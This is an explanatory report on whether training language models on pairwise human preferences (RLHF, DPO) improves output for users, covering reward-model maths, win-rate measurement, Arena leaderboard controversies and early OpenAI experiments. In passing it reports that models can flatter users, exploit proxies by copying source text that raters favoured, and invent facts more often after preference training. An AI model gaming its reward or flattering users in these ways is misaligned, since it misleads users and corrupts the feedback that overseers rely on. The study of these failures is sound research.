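# Does Training Language Models on Pairwise Human Preferences Improve Their Output for Users?

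## What is preference training, and what would count as an improvement for users?

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. Someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer gathers thousands of these choices, often many more, and changes the model so that it produces more answers like the chosen ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) says that some kind of preference training has been a basic requirement for a good model since late 2023.

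Preference training is appealing because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and far easier than to write down a rule for what makes it good. Nobody has a formula for "clear" or "about the right length". But the person who picks the better answer is often not the person who asked the question, and people can like an answer that doesn't help them. Whether the method improves a model's output for its users therefore depends on whose judgement counts and what the output is compared with.

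### From text predictor to assistant

Developers start with a pretrained model, also called a base model, which has been trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling rules and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained further from a Llama base, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

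A language model learns to answer requests instead of just continuing the text mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers token by token. People used to write most of these examples, but stronger models now write many of them.

But example answers alone don't show a model everything that makes an answer good. Suppose a user types, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? Two sentences, please." A good example answer explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of those drugs, and sends the user to a pharmacist first. As Sebastian Raschka points out, an example like this does not identify which of its features set it apart from other acceptable answers. It could be the brevity, the warning or the tone. If somebody compares the short reply with a friendly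 full page on pain relief and chooses the short one, the training data also records which of the two answers is better for this request.

SFT followed by preference training was the whole recipe in 2022. Current recipes are longer, and many add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program tests whether the sum is right or the code runs, without using human preferences. By Lambert's account, the Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 on about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Some developers leave preferences out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers chose checkable rewards over RLHF because every prompt in the training set could be checked automatically. Others combine the two methods. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using checkable rewards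 for tasks with an objective test and a learned model of preferences for the rest.

The quality of a finished chat model is weak evidence of what preference training contributed to it. Measuring that contribution requires an experiment that adds or removes only that stage.

### One prompt, two answers, one choice

Each example in the training data consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the one that somebody preferred. The model being trained, or a closely related one, usually generates both answers. Some developers ask raters to use a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but most then reduce the rating to a win or loss. Others ask raters to rank several answers at once, which is quicker because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

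A preference label marks one answer as better than another, but both may be wrong. If the preferred answer was shorter, friendlier and more accurate, the data doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) divide the data into four parts: the prompts, the source of one answer, the source of the other, and the process that produces the choice. The developer can specify the first three, but the last depends on the people and the setting. A preference is therefore always relative to the prompts, the answers compared and the people choosing.

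### Turning choices into scores

In RLHF, the next step is to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers usually make one from the SFT model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. To learn scores from choices, they need a link between the two, and the standard link is the Bradley–Terry model. Write s(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then

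P(A chosen over B) = exp(s(x, A)) / [exp(s(x, A)) + exp(s(x, B))] = σ(s(x, A) − s(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Training then adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices. If A is the answer that the person chose, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

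loss = −log σ(s(x, A) − s(x, B))

with natural logarithms. When the reward model puts the chosen answer ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. With the order reversed it is 1.31. The developer averages this over the whole set of comparisons and lowers the average.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a high score does not show that an answer is good in itself. The formula also gives each answer one score for everybody, so the scores cannot distinguish strong disagreement between people from a mild preference they all share. Suppose 60% of people firmly want the short reply and 40% firmly want the long one. The best-fitting gap is about 0.4, the same as it would be if everyone mildly preferred the short reply.

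### Training against the scores

With a reward model in hand, the developer turns to reinforcement learning. The language model receives prompts and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in the early work usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Without a brake, this drifts towards text that the reward model happens to overrate. The brake is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) for the starting model's probability, usually that of the SFT model. The aim is to

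maximise: average of s(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers that the trained model itself writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

The number β controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its starting point. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become about 150 times more probable than it was (a rise of 5 in its log-probability) loses 0.5 from its score, so its reward must be at least 0.5 higher to justify the change. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. The penalty also keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring reply every time.

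### DPO: the same aim without a reward model

Running several models at once in a reinforcement learning loop is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it, now known as DPO. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the starting model's probabilities and reweights them by score:

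π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(s(x, y) / β)

One can read this equation backwards. If a model is the ideal one for some set of scores, then its probabilities reveal those scores:

s(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is hopeless to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and there the term cancels. Put what remains into the reward-model loss, and the result is a loss for the language model itself:

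loss = −log σ(β · log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β · log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)])

Here again, A is the chosen answer and B is the rejected one. Before training, the model assigns the same probabilities as the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training with β = 0.1 then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The difference is 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the loss is about 0.47. Each pair also has less effect on training as the model learns to rank it correctly, so pairs that it still ranks wrongly get more weight.

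The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Changes of −1 and −6 would also give 0.47, but the model would then be less likely to write even the answer that the person liked. Lambert describes this as common in practice. Both answers become less likely, the rejected one more so, and it is unclear where the lost probability goes.

DPO and RLHF have the same objective in theory, but they learn from different text. In RLHF, the model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them, while standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. Zhang and Ranganath prove that lowering the DPO loss therefore does not necessarily raise the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people choose one model's answer over another's. DPO is much simpler to run, which largely explains why so many experiments use it.

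### Who does the choosing

Comparisons traditionally come from paid raters, who follow written guidelines and mostly compare responses to requests that somebody else wrote. Companies buy this work from specialist vendors. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract that costs around $500,000 and delivers data weekly for six weeks, with a good share of the early batches unusable.

Preferences can come from end users, who judge the answers to their own prompts. OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and let them pick. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) trained models on ratings from an earlier project. In that project, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts, rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the one they rated highest.

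Products also generate many cheaper signals, such as a thumbs-up, a click on one of two options, a request for a new answer, or a closed tab. These signals are harder to interpret. For example, a closed tab may mean that the user gave up or that they got what they needed.

A growing share of "preference" data involves no human choice. An LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a person, can compare two answers at a fraction of the cost. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the judge is given a written principle to choose by. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisier than a model's but much less biased. Some developers don't use a judge either. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a very small model of the same family. This is a preference in a loose sense at best, and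 success with such data is only indirect evidence about training on human choices.

### Relevance, quality and four kinds of evidence

Relevance is how well an answer addresses the request, uses appropriate evidence and leaves out everything else. Quality is broader, and measures how well the answer meets standards that can be stated in advance, including correctness, completeness, clarity, safety and relevance. If a user wants two sentences about taking two drugs together, a full page on pain relief could be accurate but have low relevance. A two-sentence reply that wrongly called the combination harmless would be brief and on topic, but its quality would be poor because it would be incorrect and unsafe.

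A preference is a fact about a person, and it can differ from a judgment of quality. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) gives the example of readers who dislike a certain kind of story but grant that it is well written. The paper also separates the third-party view of someone who only reads the output from the first-person view of the user who worked with the model to produce it. This distinction matters for how preference data is usually collected. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern at OpenAI with a team of about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they warned that a rater who sees only the prompt may misjudge what its writer intended.

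Evidence that preference training helps users comes in four kinds, and they stand at different distances from the user's actual interests.

| Kind of evidence | Where it comes from | What it records | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater preference | Paid readers with guidelines | Which answer they choose or score higher | What the user meant and already knew |
| User preference | End users, when someone asks them | Which answer they choose, or how they rate it | Errors that the user cannot spot |
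| User behaviour | Logs of a product in use | Clicks, edits, repeat requests, return visits | Why the user acted |
| User outcome | A later check on the user | Whether the task succeeded or the decision was sound | Little, but it is slow and costly to collect |

A thumbs-up counts as user preference because the user is giving an opinion, while asking for a new answer counts as behaviour. The clearest behavioural evidence comes from an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do.

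The four measures can give different results for the same pair of answers. If the long ibuprofen page ended by reassuring the user that the combination is usually fine, a rater with no medical training might choose it for its thoroughness. The user, who hoped to hear that, might rate it highly and come back the next day with another question. Their blood pressure could still be worse a month later, and the first three measures would not show it.

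Each of those records is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what one wants. Over-optimisation means training so hard on a proxy that its score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at the measured task, but the measure was wrong. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice, is the obvious risk when the proxy is someone's approval.

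### Better than which model?

A claim of improvement also needs a baseline, the model that the preference-trained model is compared with. Studies use three baselines, and the same preference-trained model can look much improved against one and barely changed against another.

Preference training looks most effective when the comparison is with a pretrained model, which may not answer the user at all. Much of that gain comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Comparing the preference-trained model with the SFT model it started from is a fairer test of what human preferences add, though the preference-trained model has still had more training and more data. A stricter experiment would give the SFT model extra training on the chosen answers alone, so that it lacks only the contrast with the rejected ones.

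The remaining baseline is a model that has already had preference training. Kirk and colleagues, for example, began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had tuned on its own preference data before release. An improvement over that model shows what further preferences from a new group of people add. A lack of improvement would not show that preference training is useless, because the baseline had already been through it.

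The choice of baseline greatly affects how large the benefit of preference training appears. Suppose a preference-trained model beats its SFT version 60% of the time, and the SFT version beats the pretrained model 70% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula held for the models as wholes, the preference-trained model would beat the pretrained one about 78% of the time. SFT would raise the model's score by 0.85, and preference training would raise it by another 0.41. Someone who saw only the 78% would credit preference training with the whole gap, even though two-thirds of it came from imitating example answers.

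## How are gains in quality and relevance measured?

The most common measure is the win rate. If people choose the new model's answer in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, its win rate is 55%. Researchers usually count a tie as half a win for each side. They also hide the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers, because people may favour a company they like or the first answer they read.

Any win rate from a sample has a margin of error. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons, the 95% margin is about

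1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.031, or about 3 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 58%. With 100 comparisons, the margin would be almost 10 points, and 55% would be compatible with no difference. The comparisons also have to be independent. If ten raters make all 1,000 choices on the same fifty prompts, one rater's taste or one odd prompt affects many of those choices, and the real margin is wider.

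Researchers often convert win rates to Elo points, the scale chess federations use to rank players. A gap of d points means the stronger side wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one unit of Bradley–Terry score equal to about 174 Elo points. A 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points, and a 64% win rate to a gap of about 100 points.

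### What rater noise does to a win rate

Raters misread answers, hurry and click the wrong button. Suppose careful readers would choose the new model's answer 70% of the time, but raters record the opposite choice one time in five, at random. The new model keeps 80% of the wins it should have had and gains 20% of the losses:

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62

If raters pick the wrong answer at random in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of 70% shows up as 62%. Random errors at this rate pull results towards 50%, which makes a real gain look smaller but doesn't reverse it. Biased errors are worse. If raters pick the longer answer whenever they are unsure, the wordier model's win rate will be too high, and collecting more comparisons will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

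Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of the noise in their judgments. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed about 73% of the time, and that a separate group agreed about 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from random mistakes, 73% agreement would imply that each rater picks the wrong answer about 16% of the time, and a true win rate of 70% would be measured as 64%. But raters also disagree because they want different things from an answer, and in that case there is no single true win rate.

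Some studies report kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. It equals (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to compare AI-written answers with real ones from question-and-answer sites, and reported kappas between 0.67 and 0.76. If chance agreement is 50%, those kappas correspond to raw agreement of roughly 84% to 88%. This is higher than the contractors' 73%, but some pairs of answers are much easier to tell apart than others, so these people weren't necessarily better raters.

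### Scores for a single answer

Raters can also score each answer separately, say from 1 to 7. Absolute ratings can reveal that both answers are bad, which a win rate cannot. But one rater may give a 5 to an answer that another gives a 7, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people labelled more consistently when comparing two items than when using an absolute scale.

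An overall score still combines relevance with other qualities, so researchers need to ask about relevance separately to find out whether it improved. For the ibuprofen question, a rater could check whether the reply specifically addresses blood pressure tablets, whether it stays within two sentences, and whether anything in it could be cut without loss. If the answer cites sources, a rater can check each claim against them. If the cited pages support seven of an answer's ten factual claims, the answer scores 70% for support, regardless of how well it is written.

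Rating each criterion separately also introduces errors. Someone who likes an answer tends to rate it higher on every criterion, and a rater without medical training cannot judge medical accuracy even when the form lists it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Having them judge accuracy and other qualities separately improved the language models' judgments, particularly on facts, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'.

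### Public comparison sites

The most widely quoted win rates come from Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, after which the site reveals the models' names. Votes cast after the reveal do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The votes measure user preference, as defined earlier, because the voter wrote the prompt. But many visitors come to try out models and may not need the answers.

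Counting wins alone would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents. The site first used Elo's chess rating method. It switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The site gives each model a single strength, β, which replaces an answer's score in the formula, and chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes at once.

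Researchers described by Michigan Engineering tested several scoring systems by comparing their rankings with held-back votes. Bradley–Terry could be accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, while Glicko, a method from e-sports, coped better with uneven numbers. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site has since started to give more weight to rare match-ups, drop surplus copies of very common prompts (about a tenth of all votes) and remove voters with statistically odd patterns. The reweighting widens the confidence intervals, so more models tie. The site now shows the best and worst rank that those intervals allow beside each model's rank.

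The votes also reward presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site adjusts for it by adding style to the formula:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ · z)

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters give it. The fit estimates γ together with the model strengths, β. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total, so a gap of 20 tokens gives a z of only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. If γ were 1 and one of two equally strong models wrote answers three times as long as the other's, z would be 0.5 and the longer answer would win 62% of the time. The adjusted leaderboard excludes this effect of style by ranking models by β.

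Li and colleagues also adjusted for headings, bold text and lists, but length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a rival leaderboard. Tone matters too. In a later analysis by Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

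These adjustments do not separate padding from useful detail. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, and the formula may count part of that benefit as style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call for randomised trials of length and formatting. The size of style's effect also depends on the task. In August 2025 LMArena used unadjusted scores for its search leaderboard while it studied why style had a different effect there.

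### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the site's reply

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models that fell on the leaderboard when Arena corrected for tone. Arena had already said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers have strong reasons to aim for a high rank on a widely watched leaderboard.

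In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of about 2 million comparisons and 243 models from Chatbot Arena. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. They found that a few companies had privately tested many unnamed variants and could choose to publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good.

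The size of the gain from testing several variants is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that such figures depend on how widely the simulation spreads the variants' scores, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of their comparisons, while one that leads by 11 points wins less than 52%.

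Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The criticism still stands, because a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. The effect here is small, since a 17-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 52.4%. Two different versions of a larger model ended up 38 points apart. Arena regards picking the better version as a service to developers and users, which is true if the votes track usefulness.

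 If they partly track length and tone, developers end up selecting for those as well.

Access to the site's data is another advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. To test how much such data helps, they fine-tuned a model three times, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena conversations. As that share increased, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena pointed out that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not directly measure human votes. But it shows that a model can improve a lot on one site's kind of prompt without doing better on a broad test of knowledge. The site's prompts are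 also unusual. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. If a model was tested this way, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release.

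Even a perfectly fair leaderboard would compare finished products, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

### LLM judges and the length problem

Researchers often use an LLM judge in place of people, and some also have a model play the user. Judges can appear very accurate when ranking whole models. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Chatbot Arena's human rankings. But a judge can rank models correctly while misjudging many individual answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Gutierrez and colleagues cite work that found the reverse, where judges that did well on single answers ranked models poorly.

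Judges, like people, favour long answers. Preference training often makes answers longer, so a measured gain may mostly reflect length unless the scores are corrected for it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) made this correction for AlpacaEval, a test of 805 prompts in which a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. They fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much the two answers differ in length, and how hard the prompt is. They then set the length difference to zero and averaged the predictions to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

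They tested the correction by telling the same model to be brief or detailed. Depending on the instruction, the model's win rate ranged from about 23% to 64% without the correction and from about 42% to 52% with it. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction makes it much harder to raise a score by padding answers, but it has the same weakness as Arena's style adjustment, and a close match with Arena shows only that the judge predicts Arena's votes.

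*Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with a large collection of standard tests and found no correlation with concrete measures of alignment. A higher win rate from an LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that answers have become more accurate.

### Which offline scores predict what people will prefer?

Developers can cheaply check a reward model before spending money on training with it. They take pairs of answers that people have already judged and count how often the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. In 2024, LMArena argued for better checks, noting that training with a reward model can cost millions of dollars.

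Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether such checks predict which trained models people prefer. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected about 12,000 votes. A reward model's accuracy on human preference pairs was among the best predictors of which copies people liked, while its ability to spot correct answers was a weaker predictor. This is the right kind of experiment because it compares reward model scores with human judgments of the trained models. But nine reward models is a small sample, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already had preference training.

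Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model must usually pick the one good answer out of four. Its scores predicted performance well when the reward model only selected the best of a language model's answers. They predicted performance less well in reinforcement learning, where the outcome also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. The study measured performance with benchmarks, so it leaves open the question about human preference. Neither study compared its scores with the results of a live product test.

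According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), since July 2026 it has also used reward models based on its users' preferences to rank models. These rankings reflect the reward models' mistakes as well as the voters'.

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for preferences, but Gutierrez and colleagues found that reweighting their questions can help. They took the results of more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions and learned a weight for each question so that the weighted total ranked the models by helpfulness. They fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters, where the correlation with the helpfulness ranking rose from 0.15 for the plain average to 0.71 for the weighted total. With a different definition of helpfulness, it reached only 0.33. Both helpfulness rankings came from reward models rather than people, so the work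 shows that benchmarks contain some information about reward model scores, but not how well they would predict people's choices.

### Is win rate the right target?

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can support. They start from two requirements. If there is one prompt and each model has one possible answer, a model's evaluation must rise with the probability that people choose its answer. And when there are many prompts and answers, each must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only one kind of measure meets both requirements:

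average of h(probability that people choose the model's answer over the opponent's)

The average runs over prompts and over both models' answers, and h is any function that always increases. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the average is the ordinary win rate. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second requirement, because the model might rarely write the answers in that set.

The proof settles less than its conclusion suggests, because the choice of h can change which model scores higher. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common. Against the same opponent, people choose model A's answers 60% of the time on both kinds, and model B's 95% of the time on one and 20% on the other. Model A has the higher win rate, 60% against 57.5%. But if h is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the win rate on each kind of prompt, A averages 0.41 and B averages 0.78. RLHF corresponds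 to the log-odds version, so it would favour B, even though people choose A's answers more often. The choice of opponent can also affect which model scores higher, unless the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly.

The theory predicts how well a simple alternative to preference training should work. In this alternative, a model writes pairs of answers and is then trained to imitate the preferred ones. Its win rate over the original model should be 0.5 plus twice the variance, across the original model's answers, of the average probability that people prefer each answer over another of the model's answers. If half the answers are good and half are bad, and people always prefer a good answer to a bad one, the predicted win rate is 62.5%. If all the answers are equally good, the theory predicts no improvement.

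In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, imitation performed about as predicted, while RLHF fell well short of its theoretical potential. Among RLHF variants, success at optimizing the training objective predicted win rate better than the choice of objective did. A judge model both supplied the preferences and scored the results, so these experiments test the training methods and not people's reactions.

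The larger limit of win rate is that it relies on preference data alone. If voters like confident errors, a model that makes them will have a high win rate, and researchers won't be able to detect the problem from the data. Win rate is a sound measure of what people choose, but researchers have to collect other data to measure accuracy or relevance.

### When votes and judges disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared the traits language models associate with popularity to the traits of popular answers. They gathered 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Famous questions attract more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then sorted the answers into four levels of popularity. They then asked language models to write an answer for each level, and scored all the answers for logic (explicit claims and support), affect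 (emotional appeal) and expression (memorable wording).

When the models aimed for more engagement, they made their reasoning more explicit by adding evidence, causal explanation and steps. On the real sites, votes were positively associated with affect and expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit logic. A formula trained to rank the AI-written answers by their target level did not work on real ones, with a correlation of −0.07. LLM judges also did badly. They picked the most popular of four real answers between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

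Votes are only a proxy for preference, so they don't show that the judges have bad taste. Votes depend on who saw an answer and when, and a moving story can win more of them than a correct explanation. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signals of engagement, not direct measurements of preference, and the associations they found don't show that emotional writing causes people to vote for an answer. When their 100 annotators chose between an AI-written answer and a matched real one, they said they were more willing to like or endorse the AI-written one in 60% of comparisons, although they judged it the less human of the two in 93%.

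## Do raters prefer preference-trained answers to supervised ones?

Raters mostly prefer preference-trained answers. In the best-known early experiment, paid raters chose a preference-trained model's answers over those of a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. But the preference-trained models in that experiment also invented facts at least twice as often as the supervised ones. Raters' choices depend heavily on their instructions, and in most recent experiments language models judge the answers instead of people.

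### Raters who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran one of the first tests of preference training on a large language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the first task, which tested style, the model continued a passage from a book, and raters picked the most cheerful of four continuations. Raters preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's 88% of the time, and to those of a model trained against an automatic sentiment classifier 77% of the time, so the human choices contained information that the classifier's scores did not. Training on 20,000 choices brought no visible further gain.

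For the harder task of summarization, the researchers collected 60,000 choices between summaries for each of two sources, Reddit posts and news articles. They trained the supervised baseline to imitate human-written summaries. Raters preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to the baseline's 97% of the time for Reddit and 80% for news. Raters also preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, which worried the researchers.

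The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. A program that only copied the first three sentences won 55% of comparisons with the model on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

Raters had some reason to like copying. Their instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per model from each of two sources, they found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, against 8 and 19 of the supervised model's. But copying is also quick to check for, so raters could work faster by mostly looking for it. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the raters only 46% of the time, compared with 60% of the time with each other. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

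The 97% also doesn't isolate what preferences add to supervised training, because the winning model had no supervised training. The researchers also tried preference training on top of the supervised model. That version copied far less, but raters preferred the copying model to it 80% of the time for Reddit posts and 74% for news.

### The same task with better-trained raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and worked much more closely with the raters. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers also now started preference training from the supervised model.

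Raters compared each model's summaries of posts with the summaries that the posts' own authors had written. They preferred the summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, but preferred those from a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time. These were separate comparisons, but if the Bradley–Terry formula held, raters would prefer the small preference-trained model's summaries to the large supervised model's about 67% of the time.

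These raters judged summaries that simply copied from Reddit posts poorly. In the earlier experiment, raters had preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human summary 97% of the time. The two teams filtered the posts differently, but the difference in results is probably mainly due to how the raters were trained. For news, the new raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked those judgments by hand. News stories tend to put the main points first, so the earlier raters may have been right to prefer copied text in some cases.

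The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated that this explained about a third of the gap between the supervised and preference-trained models with 6.7 billion parameters. After they corrected for length, raters still preferred the summaries from the preference-trained model of that size to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Raters also scored coverage, accuracy and coherence separately. The preference-trained models did better on all three, with the biggest improvement in coverage. In one post, a man asks for tips before going to the beach with a girl he has just met. The supervised model's summary mentions that he is going on a date at the beach and wants to know what to bring. The preference-trained model's summary also includes that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous. It is longer, but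 the added details would matter to anyone giving advice. Raters gave the preference-trained model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model's.

### How much of InstructGPT's gain came from preferences?

With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from one task to whatever customers typed. Nearly half of the requests were for generated text, and others were for brainstorming, answers to questions or rewriting. The supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts with example answers, and the contractors then ranked several models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. The test prompts came from customers who had not contributed to the training data.

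The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, the same as the largest GPT-3, the pretrained model from which it was made. The size of its advantage depended on the opponent:

| Opponent (175 billion parameters) | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| Supervised model | 73% |

The commonly quoted 85% win rate reflects all the training after pretraining, not just the preference stage. On the Bradley–Terry scale, it corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7. The gap between InstructGPT and the supervised model was about 1.0, so a little under three-fifths of the total gain came from the preference stage. This split is rough because the win rates have margins of 2 to 4 points and the formula only approximates how raters choose. The same arithmetic would also put the prompted GPT-3 slightly above the supervised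 model, although it ranked lower in the researchers' results.

The supervised model was also at a disadvantage. InstructGPT took about twelve times as much computation to train, though both took far less than pretraining. InstructGPT's training also used rankings for many more prompts than the supervised model had example answers for. The experiment therefore shows that the extra stage as a whole was worthwhile, but not whether the contractors could have achieved the same result by writing tens of thousands more example answers.

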